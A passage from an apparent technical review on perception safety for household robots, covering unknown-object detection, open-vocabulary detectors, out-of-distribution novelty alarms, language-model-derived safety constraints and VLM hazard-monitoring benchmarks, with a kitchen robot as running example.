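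*Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) reports the best recent result on a robot. The system learns what a humanoid robot's empty table looks like from 7,500 images taken under different lighting and from different angles. When there are objects on the table, a neural network reconstructs the image without them, and the software draws boxes where the image and the reconstruction differ. A classifier then names the contents of each box, choosing from about 43,000 nouns.

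The team tested the system on 38 images containing 48 unusual objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier. It found and named objects correctly up to 82.6% of the time. The best version of YOLOE, a general detector with a built-in list of 4,585 words, did so 14.2% of the time. *Asset-Centric Metric-Semantic Maps of Indoor Environments* (2025) likewise found YOLOE inadequate indoors when no one specified what to look for.

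The comparison favours the system that already had images of the table. In a home, the method would need images covering the normal variation in every room, and it might flag a moved cushion or a new tablecloth. A garment bag that hung on the door while the robot collected its images would count as part of the room. Allgeuer and colleagues also tried the method with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage. It worked on some example images from new viewpoints, but the fuselage was also a fixed environment.

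Because this classifier assigns a name to nearly everything, it would rarely set `u` to true. The designers would have to set `u` from the boxes alone or connect the names to the shield's rules, as in work on detectors that take text queries.

These studies used different images and scores, so their results don't form a single trend in error rates from 2017 to 2026. Within each comparison, the new method reduced errors, by about half in the 2017 test and by more than three quarters in the tabletop test of Zhou and colleagues. Errors remained frequent, except on a table the system had encountered before.

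### What counts as an error, and as unknown

All of these scores give harmless and dangerous mistakes the same weight. Calling a hair clip a book counts as one error, and so does calling a mandoline a chopping board. The totals can also count one object many times. In the 2017 test, the software often kept several boxes for one object, and each scene appeared in 30 images, so a single lamp could account for dozens of the 18,331 errors. Such totals can't be converted into injuries or mistakes per day in a home.

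Hosoya and colleagues point out that two common measures count only the unknown objects that a detector mislabels as a known class. A detector that ignored every unknown object would get a perfect score on both. Both scores also depend on the confidence threshold, and so does the ranking of methods. Some studies count every box with at least 5% confidence, which includes many boxes that a robot would never act on.

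An object is "unknown" in these tests if the researchers withheld its class or left it off the list. In the 2017 study, they mapped rocking chairs, swivel chairs and armchairs to COCO's single class "chair", which made all three known. With a narrower mapping, detecting a rocking chair as a "chair" would have counted as an error. Whether a mandoline counts as a knife would depend on the same choice. Researchers can only score the results if somebody has photographed and labelled the withheld classes, so the tests probably contain few of the strangest things in people's homes.

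The definition of an object is also unclear. Hosoya and colleagues ask whether a car's tyres count as separate objects, and conclude that nobody can define the task of finding every unknown object well enough to score it. They suggest limiting the unknowns to a named group, such as animals or traffic signs. For the kitchen robot, the group could be hand tools, which would include the mandoline but not the garment bag or a puddle of oil. The designers would then have to list the groups.

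Even a perfect score would leave out dangerous combinations of familiar things, such as the dog asleep on the stairs.

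## Tests of open-vocabulary detectors as a wider safety vocabulary

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever classes someone names in words when it runs. To make an ordinary detector recognize mandoline slicers, the kitchen robot's designers would have to collect photographs of slicers and retrain it. With an open-vocabulary detector, they can type "mandoline slicer". Adding new propositions therefore takes much less work, but the detector still looks only for things on its list of names.

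### Matching image regions to names

These detectors build on VLMs trained on huge collections of images and text from the internet. One part of the model converts a region of the image into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Another part converts each name into an embedding of the same length. Training pushes the embeddings of matching images and words close together. The detector compares the region's embedding e with the embedding tᵢ of every name on the list, often using the cosine of the angle between them, and picks the closest:

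`label = the name i with the largest cos(e, tᵢ)`

Suppose the region shows the slicer and the similarities, in invented numbers, are 0.27 for "chopping board", 0.24 for "knife" and 0.15 for "bowl". The detector then labels the slicer "chopping board". If the designers add "mandoline slicer" to the list and its similarity is 0.33, the detector labels the slicer correctly without retraining. If nobody thinks of adding it, the detector mislabels the slicer, just as one with fixed classes would.

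For each image, the detector returns boxes, each with a name and a score. The robot's code could set `holding_slicer` to true whenever a box named "mandoline slicer" overlaps the gripper and its score passes a threshold. This provides the sensor test, but the designers still need a rule and a model for the new proposition and have to recompute the shield.

Grouping object names under one proposition can avoid the need to recompute the shield when a name is added. If `holding_sharp_object` is true whenever the gripper holds anything on a list of sharp things, adding "mandoline slicer" to that list changes only the labeling function. The shield's proof still applies as long as the robot can put down a slicer as quickly as the abstraction assumes it can put down a knife.

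### The closed list of names

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on internet data had solved the problem of unknown objects. They ran seven open-vocabulary detectors twice on 4,952 COCO images. In the first run, the detectors searched for all 80 classes. In the second, the team removed the names of the classes labelled in each image, so a detector would search a picture of a dog on a sofa for only the other 78. Any box in the second run was therefore an error.

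The detectors drew between 23 and 300 wrong boxes per image. These totals are inflated because the team set no minimum score, and four of the detectors drew exactly 100 or 300 boxes in every image, presumably their maximum. With a threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the accepted boxes were correct. For VLDet, the best of the seven, this works out at about ten wrong boxes per image. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted boxes correct, VLDet made an error in roughly one image in 13 but lost more than half of its correct detections.

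The test is harsher than most homes would be, since a sensible list would name most things in view. The detectors also date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones can still do badly with a general list, as YOLOE did in the tabletop test by Allgeuer and colleagues. The seven detectors also missed many objects, correctly matching only 37% to 44% of the labelled ones even with all 80 names.

Miller and colleagues also tried adding decoys to the list, either random strings such as "braxl" or random embeddings that correspond to no word. The detector rejects a region as unknown if the region is closer to a decoy than to any real name, which would give the kitchen robot a way to set `u`.

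| Detector and decoys | Correct detections | Wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR, no decoys | 15,818 | 1,485,600 |
| OV-DETR, 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 |
| Detic, standard version | 14,670 | 495,200 |
| Detic, 5 random embeddings | 10,070 | 6,346 |
| Detic, 100 random embeddings | 371 | 0 |

Five random embeddings, used as decoys, removed 99% of Detic's wrong boxes and 31% of its correct ones. With 100 decoys, Detic detected almost nothing. Other detectors hardly responded to the decoys, and the team could not find a design feature that explained the difference. The team concluded that none of the methods was reliable enough for safety-critical use.

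Another response would be to list every noun in the dictionary. The team tested longer lists only on models that classify whole images. As it added related names, the models became less accurate and worse at rejecting unknown objects, because each new name was another possible wrong answer. Detectors that score every name separately have a similar problem. If each name had an independent 0.1% chance of producing a false box in an image, 100 hazard names would produce at least one false box in about 10% of images, and 1,000 names would do so in about 63%.

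A language model could instead suggest names for each scene. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examines systems in which an open-vocabulary detector searches for names supplied this way. Names outside COCO's 80 classes accounted for 48% of the detections, so the language model widened the list considerably. When the name was a COCO class, 80.9% of the detections matched a labelled box, compared with only 31.0% for other names.

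These figures cannot show how often the extra names were right. COCO has no labels for most of the things they name, so even a perfect box around a mandoline would count as a failure in the second figure. The difference between the two groups stayed at 44 to 55 percentage points for boxes of every size, so small objects probably did not cause it.

### HomeRobot and its 2023 challenge

*HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) tested an open-vocabulary detector as part of a complete household robot. The robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up and put it on another piece of furniture. In one set of simulations, the robot had perfect segmentation, with the simulator identifying every relevant object in the image. In the other, the robot used Detic, a detector from 2022. The list of names given to Detic always included the object to fetch, along with the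 types of furniture.

The team combined planned and learned methods for moving around and putting the object down. The table shows how often the robot found the object and how often it completed the whole task, as percentages of runs.

| Moving / placing | Perfect segmentation: found / completed | Detic: found / completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned / planned | 54.1% / 5.1% | 28.7% / 0.4% |
| Planned / learned | 56.5% / 13.2% | 29.4% / 0.5% |
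| Learned / planned | 65.4% / 7.3% | 21.9% / 0.6% |
| Learned / learned | 66.6% / 14.8% | 21.7% / 0.4% |

Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey (2024), in *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report*, say that changing to Detic cut overall success tenfold. In their table, success falls from 11.6% to 0.8%, which is closer to fifteenfold. They credit those numbers to *HomeRobot*, but in the table above success falls by a factor of between 12 and 37, so the two sets of numbers probably come from different versions of the benchmark. When success rates are below 1%, a few extra successes can change the ratio a lot. The share of runs in which the robot found the object is a steadier measure, and it fell by about half to two thirds.

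Detic's mistakes explain only part of the drop. The robot also had to complete four stages in a row, so failures compounded, and the learned methods had trained on perfect segmentation. Kuzma and colleagues found that Detic hurt the search for small objects much more than the search for furniture. This is a drawback for a shield because hazards such as knives and slicers are small.

The physical tests ran each of two methods 20 times in a three-room apartment. The planned method completed three runs and the learned method four. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 44%. Each method found the object in 14 runs, a better rate than in simulation, but the apartment was much smaller than the simulated homes.

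In a competition later that year, 61 teams tried to improve on these results. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner, UniTeam, completed 27 of 250 simulated runs (10.8%), while the better of the organizers' two baselines completed two. UniTeam kept Detic but had the robot check whether each step had worked and retry any that had failed. It also set a lower confidence threshold for small objects than for furniture.

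UniTeam still had trouble with wrong labels with high confidence scores. In one example, Detic labelled part of the floor as a table while the robot was carrying a knife, and the robot would have put the knife down there. The team fixed this by rejecting any "table" at floor level, but such a fix only works for mistakes that someone has already noticed.

The top three teams then had three runs each in a real apartment. UniTeam completed one run, the other two teams completed none, and the organizers' learned baseline completed two. Three runs each are too few to rank the systems. After the competition, UniTeam replaced Detic with a newer detector, OWL-ViT v2, and had the robot turn on the spot to photograph the whole room so that it would miss fewer objects.

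Kuzma and colleagues, who came third, combined Detic with a fixed-class detector trained on 50,000 simulator images. This raised overall success in their own tests from 0.8% to 4%, and retraining the placing skill raised it to 5.2%. They also observed that the detector could lose an object from one frame to the next. If it lost the slicer, `holding_slicer` would briefly become false, and the shield could let the arm move towards someone. The designers could keep the proposition true for a second or so after the last detection, but false detections would then last longer too.

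### Wording, rare objects and speed

The words on the list also affect what the detector finds. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) reports that detectors often have no embedding for a specific product name, such as the name of a brand of dried plums. Describing the object instead can make the detector draw false boxes around things that match only single words in the description. If the designers described the slicer as "a board with a fixed blade for slicing vegetables", the detector might draw boxes around the chopping board and the carrots.

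*LexiDet-OVD* (2026) is a benchmark that keeps the image and the intended class the same and changes only the wording, using synonyms, plurals and direct paraphrases. A resident might say "vegetable slicer" where the designers wrote "mandoline", and both terms should set the same proposition. The robot could search for every synonym and accept any match, which would catch more slicers but also cause more false alarms. One of the benchmark's image sets contains 1,000 photographs and 30 classes, but only eight of the classes are rare, which is too few to estimate how many of a home's unusual objects a detector would miss.

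A longer list of names need not slow a detector much. A detector that processes text and images separately can calculate the names' embeddings in advance, so each extra name adds only a quick comparison. Processing the image takes more computing power, and the robot in *HomeRobot* had no graphics processor for it. Yenamandra and colleagues ran Detic on a desktop computer connected through a household router, and the robot stopped after most movements to wait for an up-to-date image. Stopping to wait is safe enough if nothing else is moving. They also tried a more elaborate mapping method, which took up to five seconds per frame. A robot that kept moving at half a metre per second would cover 2.5 metres in that time.

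*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) divides the work among several small processors that run at different rates, so software that tracks a known hazard can update the hazard's position without waiting for the detector. However, the software can't track a toddler who crawls into the room until the detector has found her.

### From a name to a rule

A correct name does not tell the robot what it should avoid doing. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to fill this gap. Their system first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images and gives each object a name. It then asks GPT-4o, one object at a time, whether certain positions would be unsafe given what the robot is holding. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answer is

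`{(laptop, above)}`

The 12 possible spatial relations include "above", "under" and "around". The system also asks whether the robot should be especially cautious near the object and whether it must keep the held object upright.

Software converts each answer into a region that the gripper must not enter. For the laptop, it extends the object's measured shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. A control barrier function h is positive outside this region, zero on its surface and negative inside. The filter accepts a motor command only if

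`ḣ ≥ −α(h)`

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the gripper is to the region, the more slowly it may approach, and at the surface it may not approach at all. In one demonstration, the team used α(h) = h² for normal movement and h²/4 for cautious movement. When h is 1, the normal setting lets it fall at a rate of 1 and the cautious one at 0.25.

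The filter checks the command 45 times a second and, if it breaks a constraint, calculates the closest command that satisfies all of them. A new rule adds another inequality to the calculation, with no winning region to recompute. Without a winning region, the filter doesn't plan several steps ahead as a shield does, and many constraints together could leave it with no acceptable command. To reduce this risk, the team made the rule about keeping objects upright a preference rather than a constraint.

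Brunke and colleagues checked the language model against a set of more than 50 constraints that they considered correct.

| Questions to the language model | Generated constraints that were correct | Correct constraints that it generated |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 29% | 78% |
| One at a time | 60% | 99% |

Asking one question at a time meant the model missed almost nothing, but it added about two unnecessary rules for every three correct ones. Unnecessary rules are safer than missing ones, although in a crowded kitchen the extra forbidden regions could block the robot's path. The 99% figure may be too high for other objects, because the team adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set.

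The team then tested the filter on a robot arm that a person controlled remotely, running five trajectories for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the combination. A filter that only prevented collisions reduced this to between 0% and 65%. With the full filter, the arm broke no constraints in any of the 40 trajectories. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

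These results are good evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but weaker evidence that the constraints cover every danger, because the team counted only violations of constraints the system had generated. If the language model had omitted the danger of knives near balloons, bringing them together would not have counted as a violation.

The names also come from a closed list. The system compares each object's embedding with the categories of ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and names the object after the closest category. If the list has no name for a mandoline, the system will give it another object's name, and the language model may then answer every question correctly for that other object. The scenes were static too, so a person who walked in after the mapping would not be on the map.

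The constraints on spatial relations apply to the gripper's position, so the forearm could pass through a forbidden region. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* addresses this by surrounding the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeping them all away from one moving hazard. But it only covers hazards that the robot has no reason to touch, so a robot that has to pick up a knife needs a different kind of rule.

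Each question to the language model concerns the held object and one other object. These questions might reveal that a hot drink should not pass above a dog, but they are less likely to reveal the danger of a dog asleep on the stairs, which depends on the dog, the staircase and the robot's route. A positional relation such as "above" also does not describe a lamp cord caught around a pitcher's handle. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives the example of a wet-floor sign, where the danger is the floor around the sign. It argues that designers cannot write precise rules for such situations in advance, and that the robot has to reason about each one as it arises.

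A filter can also take its rule directly from words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests one for excessive caution by running it twice in each scene with the same instruction. The controller steers the arm towards an object the instruction rules out in one run and towards a harmless object in the other. The filter treated the two objects differently, so it was not simply avoiding everything.

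*From Words to Safety* (2025) lets people in the home supply the rules. A language model converts an instruction into a structured constraint, and an open-vocabulary perception system locates the objects it mentions. If someone says "never carry the slicer near anyone", the system can therefore check its sensor data for a slicer, which it couldn't do if the instruction were only translated into LTL. The constraint must still fit one of several templates the designers wrote beforehand, and someone has to realise that the slicer is dangerous before giving the instruction.

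## Tests of whether novelty detectors find unnamed hazards

A novelty detector compares each scene with the robot's past data and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. Unlike an open-vocabulary detector, it needs no list of names, so it can catch a hazard that nobody named if the hazard looks new. Most tests measure how well detectors recognize novelty or catch a classifier's mistakes, but a hazard may involve neither.

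### Novel, wrongly perceived and hazardous

A scene can be novel or hazardous even if the software labels everything in it correctly. The table gives a household example for each combination of novelty and hazard.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | A Christmas tree on its first day in the living room | A mandoline slicer that the robot has never held |
| Familiar | The usual mug on its usual shelf | The usual dishcloth lying on the usual stove, with the burner lit |

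A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm for the tree and the slicer but not for the mug or the dishcloth. Perception errors can occur in all four cells. If the mug lies on its side, the classifier may mistake it for a bowl, which hardly matters. It may also name the cloth, the stove and the flame correctly while the cloth catches fire.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has 500 encounters a day with objects or situations. Fifty of these encounters are novel, and two involve hazards, one novel and one familiar. The detector flags 90% of novel encounters and 5% of familiar ones.

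| Encounters | Number | Alarms | Hazards | Hazards caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Familiar | 450 | 22.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| All | 500 | 67.5 | 2 | 0.95 |

The robot raises about 68 alarms a day and catches about one hazard. A better detector would help only a little, because even a perfect one would raise 50 alarms a day and would never catch the familiar hazard.

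The same number of random alarms would catch about 0.27 hazards a day, so the detector does three and a half times better than chance. This assumes that one novel encounter in 50 is hazardous, compared with one familiar encounter in 450. If hazards were equally common in both groups, the detector would do no better than chance.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

The detector receives only familiar examples during training and must then recognize everything else. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to do this. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), measures a detector h by its risk:

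`R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)`

Here R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, R_out is the error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. In the kitchen example, α is 0.1, R_in is 0.05 and R_out is 0.1, so the risk is 0.055. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk that any detector of its type can achieve as the number of familiar examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

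A detector cannot learn to spot unfamiliar inputs if they can overlap with familiar ones. For example, a clear liquid in a drinking glass looks the same whether it is water or drain cleaner, so training on more glasses of water will not help. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection with a common type of neural network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, but they find favourable cases, such as images that differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. They conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

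*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic result by assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar things. Suppose the robot judges objects by height alone, and every unfamiliar object differs by more than two centimetres from every familiar one. If the robot has seen objects 10, 13 and 25 centimetres tall, then anything from 8 to 15 or from 23 to 27 centimetres must be familiar. The detector raises an alarm for all other heights, so it never misses an unfamiliar object, and its false alarms become rarer as it sees more familiar ones.

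Without a known gap, the 10-centimetre object gives no guarantee about one of 10.1 centimetres. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that avoiding overlap isn't enough by itself, even if the algorithm can collect any number of examples before it stops. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties, such as a gap.

A kitchen may not have such a gap. A mandoline can look more like a chopping board than two chopping boards look like each other, and designers can't measure the distance to an object they haven't thought of. Even where the gap exists, the theorem covers only the top and bottom rows of the table and doesn't help separate the left column from the right.

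### Good novelty scores and missed errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that designers want an alarm when the classifier is wrong, and that novelty is only a stand-in for this. They tested how good a stand-in it is on classifiers that used three collections of small images, two of everyday subjects and one of house numbers. They added images of new classes, images with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and images an attacker had modified to cause mistakes. With two network designs, this gave 54 tests.

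The team first simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it which images came from outside the original collection. Across the 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary images, which a novelty detector is supposed to accept. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered and attacked images.

The share of errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how often new things turn up. Suppose a classifier is right about 93% of familiar images and, necessarily, wrong about all images of new classes. If a test has 100 of each, the classifier makes 107 errors and a perfect novelty detector catches 100 of them, or 93%. If only ten images in 100 are novel, as in the kitchen example, the classifier makes about six errors on familiar things and ten on novel ones, so the same detector catches only about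 61% of the errors. A benchmark with many novel images can make a detector look much safer than it would be in a home where most things are familiar.

Novelty detectors can also raise an alarm when the classifier is right. At one brightness setting in the study, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 80.4%. It was still right about four times in five, so an alarm for every brightened image would have been needless that often. In a home, evening sun through the kitchen window could cause the same kind of needless alarm.

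Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on what they counted. One method was clearly the most cautious when they counted the classifier errors it caught, but not when they counted the novel images it recognized. A team that picked its detector by novelty scores could therefore pick the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring detectors by the errors they catch, which is easy to do with labelled images. That would be a better test for the toddler whom the classifier mistakes for a dog, but not for the cloth on the stove, where the classifier makes no error.

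### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Someone also has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Many studies avoid the choice by averaging results over all thresholds.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether designers can choose good detection thresholds without examples of the problem they want to catch. They used the same three image collections, with nine kinds of problem for each, and four detection methods. They compared thresholds set from ordinary images alone with thresholds set from ordinary images plus examples of the tested problem, the other eight problems, or all nine.

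Thresholds worked best when the team had set them with examples of the right problem and no others. Examples of the other eight were a poor substitute. Adding them even made thresholds worse when the right problem was already included, apparently because its examples got lost among the rest. For designers who don't know what is coming, the team recommends using ordinary images alone and choosing the threshold that maximizes

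`√(recall × specificity)`

Recall is the share of the classifier's errors that the detector catches, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it lets through. A detector that rejects every image has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores zero. In 116 of 864 early runs with the more common F1 score, the procedure set a threshold that rejected every image.

The main comparison is a ranking, so it doesn't show how many more errors a household robot would miss. It does cast doubt on tuning the alarm with easily collected surprises, such as steam and Christmas trees, and expecting it to work for slicers. Dang and colleagues think a narrower group of related problems might work better. For the kitchen robot, that group could be unfamiliar hand tools, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

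### Linking the alarm to a safe fallback

An alarm from a novelty detector can be a good reason for caution even if it is a poor indicator of danger. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how engineers can use these alarms in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case applies only within a stated range of conditions, called the operational design domain. In the survey's traffic-sign examples, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear too few times in the training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it.

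In all three cases, the designers' tests are no longer a good reason to trust the system, so an alarm is useful even if nothing dangerous is present. But the domain is hard to define for household robots. Hodge and colleagues note that for a car meant to drive anywhere, the domain is the whole world. A robot sold for use in any home has a similar problem, because its domain would include almost everything its customers own.

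The robot also needs a safe response when the novelty detector raises an alarm, and stopping isn't always safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that keeps a safe response available at all times.

1. The designers choose a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without its learned camera perception. For a delivery drone, this could be standing in a field with the motors off.
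2. At each time step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback must reach the recovery set using only the sensors that don't depend on the camera.
3. Both plans begin with the same action, and the robot takes it.
4. If the alarm goes off at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it has already made.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground, such as a road, where it must not land. It slowed down on the near side until it had a fallback plan that would reach the far side, and then crossed. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera failed came down on the strip. The simulated drones had a perfect alarm, so the results support the planning method but not the detection.

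A kitchen robot with this controller wouldn't pick up a hot pan unless it could put the pan down again using only touch and wheel position. It also wouldn't start down the stairs unless it could finish or turn back without the camera, so it wouldn't be stranded halfway down with a laundry basket. The robot could still hit a dog asleep on the stairs during the fallback, because without the camera it has to assume that the stairs are clear.

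Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm with conformal prediction. The probability of missing a perception failure is at most

`δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV`

where δ is a rate the designers choose, n is the number of recorded failures, and TV is the total variation distance between failures in calibration and in use. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 4% and no change in conditions, the bound is 5%. To achieve 5% at all, the team needs at least 20 recorded failures. With fewer, the alarm would never be off.

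Twenty failures are easy to collect if the cause is known. In the team's aircraft simulator, a network trained on clear mornings misjudged the plane's position as soon as it rained, and the plane left the runway in all 20 runs. Engineers can simulate as much rain as they like, but failures caused by things nobody has thought of are hard to collect on purpose. A mandoline would also produce no failures to record if the camera located it accurately.

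### Familiar things in unusual combinations

The cloth and the stove are each familiar, so the robot may detect something new only if it compares whole scenes instead of single objects. Researchers call this kind of odd combination a semantic anomaly, because each object looks ordinary and the oddity is in what the scene means.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) presents an alarm for such scenes. It argues that engineers can't foresee every kind of failure, and it defines an anomaly as a departure from the ordinary experience in which the robot is known to be reliable. The software stores embeddings of observations from ordinary operation. While the robot is working, it scores how much the embedding of the current scene differs from the stored ones. To find out how ordinary scenes score, the designers compare each stored scene only with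 the others, because it would match itself perfectly.

Suppose the memory contains a dishcloth on a rail and a pan on a lit burner. To use invented numbers, ordinary scenes have a similarity of at least 0.85 to something in the memory, but a dishcloth on a lit burner has a similarity of only 0.7 to its closest match. The alarm goes off even though the robot has seen the cloth, the stove and the flame many times. This requires embeddings that capture the meaning of a scene in the context of the robot's task, and the paper found that language-based embeddings do.

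Whether the alarm goes off then depends on which scenes are in the memory. If the family dried its dishcloths over the burner while the robot was collecting scenes, the memory contains that too, and the alarm stays off. If the robot kept adding scenes as it worked, the garment bag on the door would stop causing needless alarms after a few days. But the mandoline, which is sharp enough to be a real hazard, would also stop causing alarms after a few weeks of Sunday lunches.

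Another approach is to ask a language model whether a scene looks hazardous. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that such a monitor matched human intuition, both for robots with separate perception and planning software and for those that use one network for everything. But odd scenes did not always lead to failures that the oddity could explain, particularly in the single-network robots, which can behave erratically. The paper suggests studying how this monitor could complement other kinds of novelty detectors.

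### Models that judge hazards directly

A robot could ask a VLM to look for hazards directly instead of detecting novelty. Two benchmarks with nearly identical names test this approach.

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can find hazards by controlling a simulated inspector. The model receives the inspector's view of a room, makes the inspector walk and turn for up to 20 steps, and reports the hazards it finds. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards of five types: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and dangers to children. Examples include paper beside a lit stove and kitchen knives on a television stand. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, recall is the share of hazards it finds, and the F1 score combines the two. The table gives these scores as percentages for the eight models in the current version of the benchmark,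 for one person who tried 50 of the tasks, and for a small model with extra training.

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
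| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, extra training | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

Precision was higher than recall for every untrained model except GPT-5.5, and often much higher, so the models mostly erred by missing hazards. Seed-2.0-Pro, the best of the eight, found an average of about 0.9 hazards per task, out of about three, and made about 1.3 false reports. The models were best at finding tripping hazards. None of the eight scored above 17% on dangers to children or above 14% on falling objects.

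Part of the problem was that the models barely explored. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its score dropped by only 2.4 points when the team took away its ability to walk.

The extra training more than doubled the small model's score. Yao and colleagues tested the model in rooms and with objects that its training had not included, so the model had learned something general about the five types of hazard. But the test covered the same five types as the training. The result is good evidence that a model can apply what it has learned about knives within a child's reach to a different sharp object, and weaker evidence that it can recognize a type of danger absent from its training data.

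These scores have three limitations. GPT-5.5 helped to select the hazards and also judged the answers, including its own. The images come from a simulator, and models may do better or worse on photographs. Every task contains at least one hazard, whereas most real rooms would contain none on most days. A smaller share of reports would therefore probably be correct in a home, for the same reason that 68 alarms in the kitchen example catch only one hazard.

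### A monitor with two speeds

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can warn in time when a robot itself is about to do something dangerous. Its 438 videos come from a simulator and a video generator, and are partly based on hospital injury reports. For each video, people marked when the robot visibly began to head for danger, when the harm became unavoidable, and when the harm happened. A warning gets the full 100 points if it comes after the first mark and at least 200 milliseconds before the second. Later warnings get fewer.

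The team tested 16 models: GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, and 14 open models. They also built HD-Guard, a monitor that pairs one of these open models with a larger one from outside the group. The smaller model classifies each frame as green, yellow or red. On green, the robot may continue and the monitor checks one frame a second. Red stops the robot immediately. Yellow raises the rate to five frames a second and calls the larger model, which analyzes the objects, their movement and the possible harm. The smaller model keeps classifying frames during this analysis and can still stop the robot.

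| Monitor | Warned too early | Warned at the best time | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 18.4 |

InternVL3.5-8B had the highest score, but in more than half of the videos it warned before the robot had begun to do anything dangerous. Pu and colleagues consider models with so many premature warnings impractical. HD-Guard came second overall and gave fewer than half as many premature warnings. Since every video ends in danger, the test can't measure how often these monitors would interrupt a robot that was working safely. Newer models may do better than the ones in the table.

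HD-Guard took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, compared with 6.25 seconds for one larger model that the team tested alone. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about one and a half metres in 3.1 seconds. The team notes that the monitor's warnings tend to come early, which offsets some of the delay. They also found that the larger model sometimes missed a danger because it received only the last two frames. If the dog lay down on the stairs ten seconds ago and the laundry basket now blocks the view, those frames may not show the dog.

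### What novelty alarms add

These hazard-spotting models have their own lists, since someone chose the five types of danger in one benchmark and the causes of injury in the other. A novelty alarm needs no such list, so it can make the robot careful around a pottery kiln even if nobody on the design team has ever considered kilns and no model can identify the danger of going near one.

The alarm is also more useful if the robot's response is mild. A robot that stopped 68 times a day until a resident came to help would be worthless, but slowing down for ten seconds each time would add up to only about 11 minutes a day. Those ten seconds would also give a larger model time to analyze the scene.

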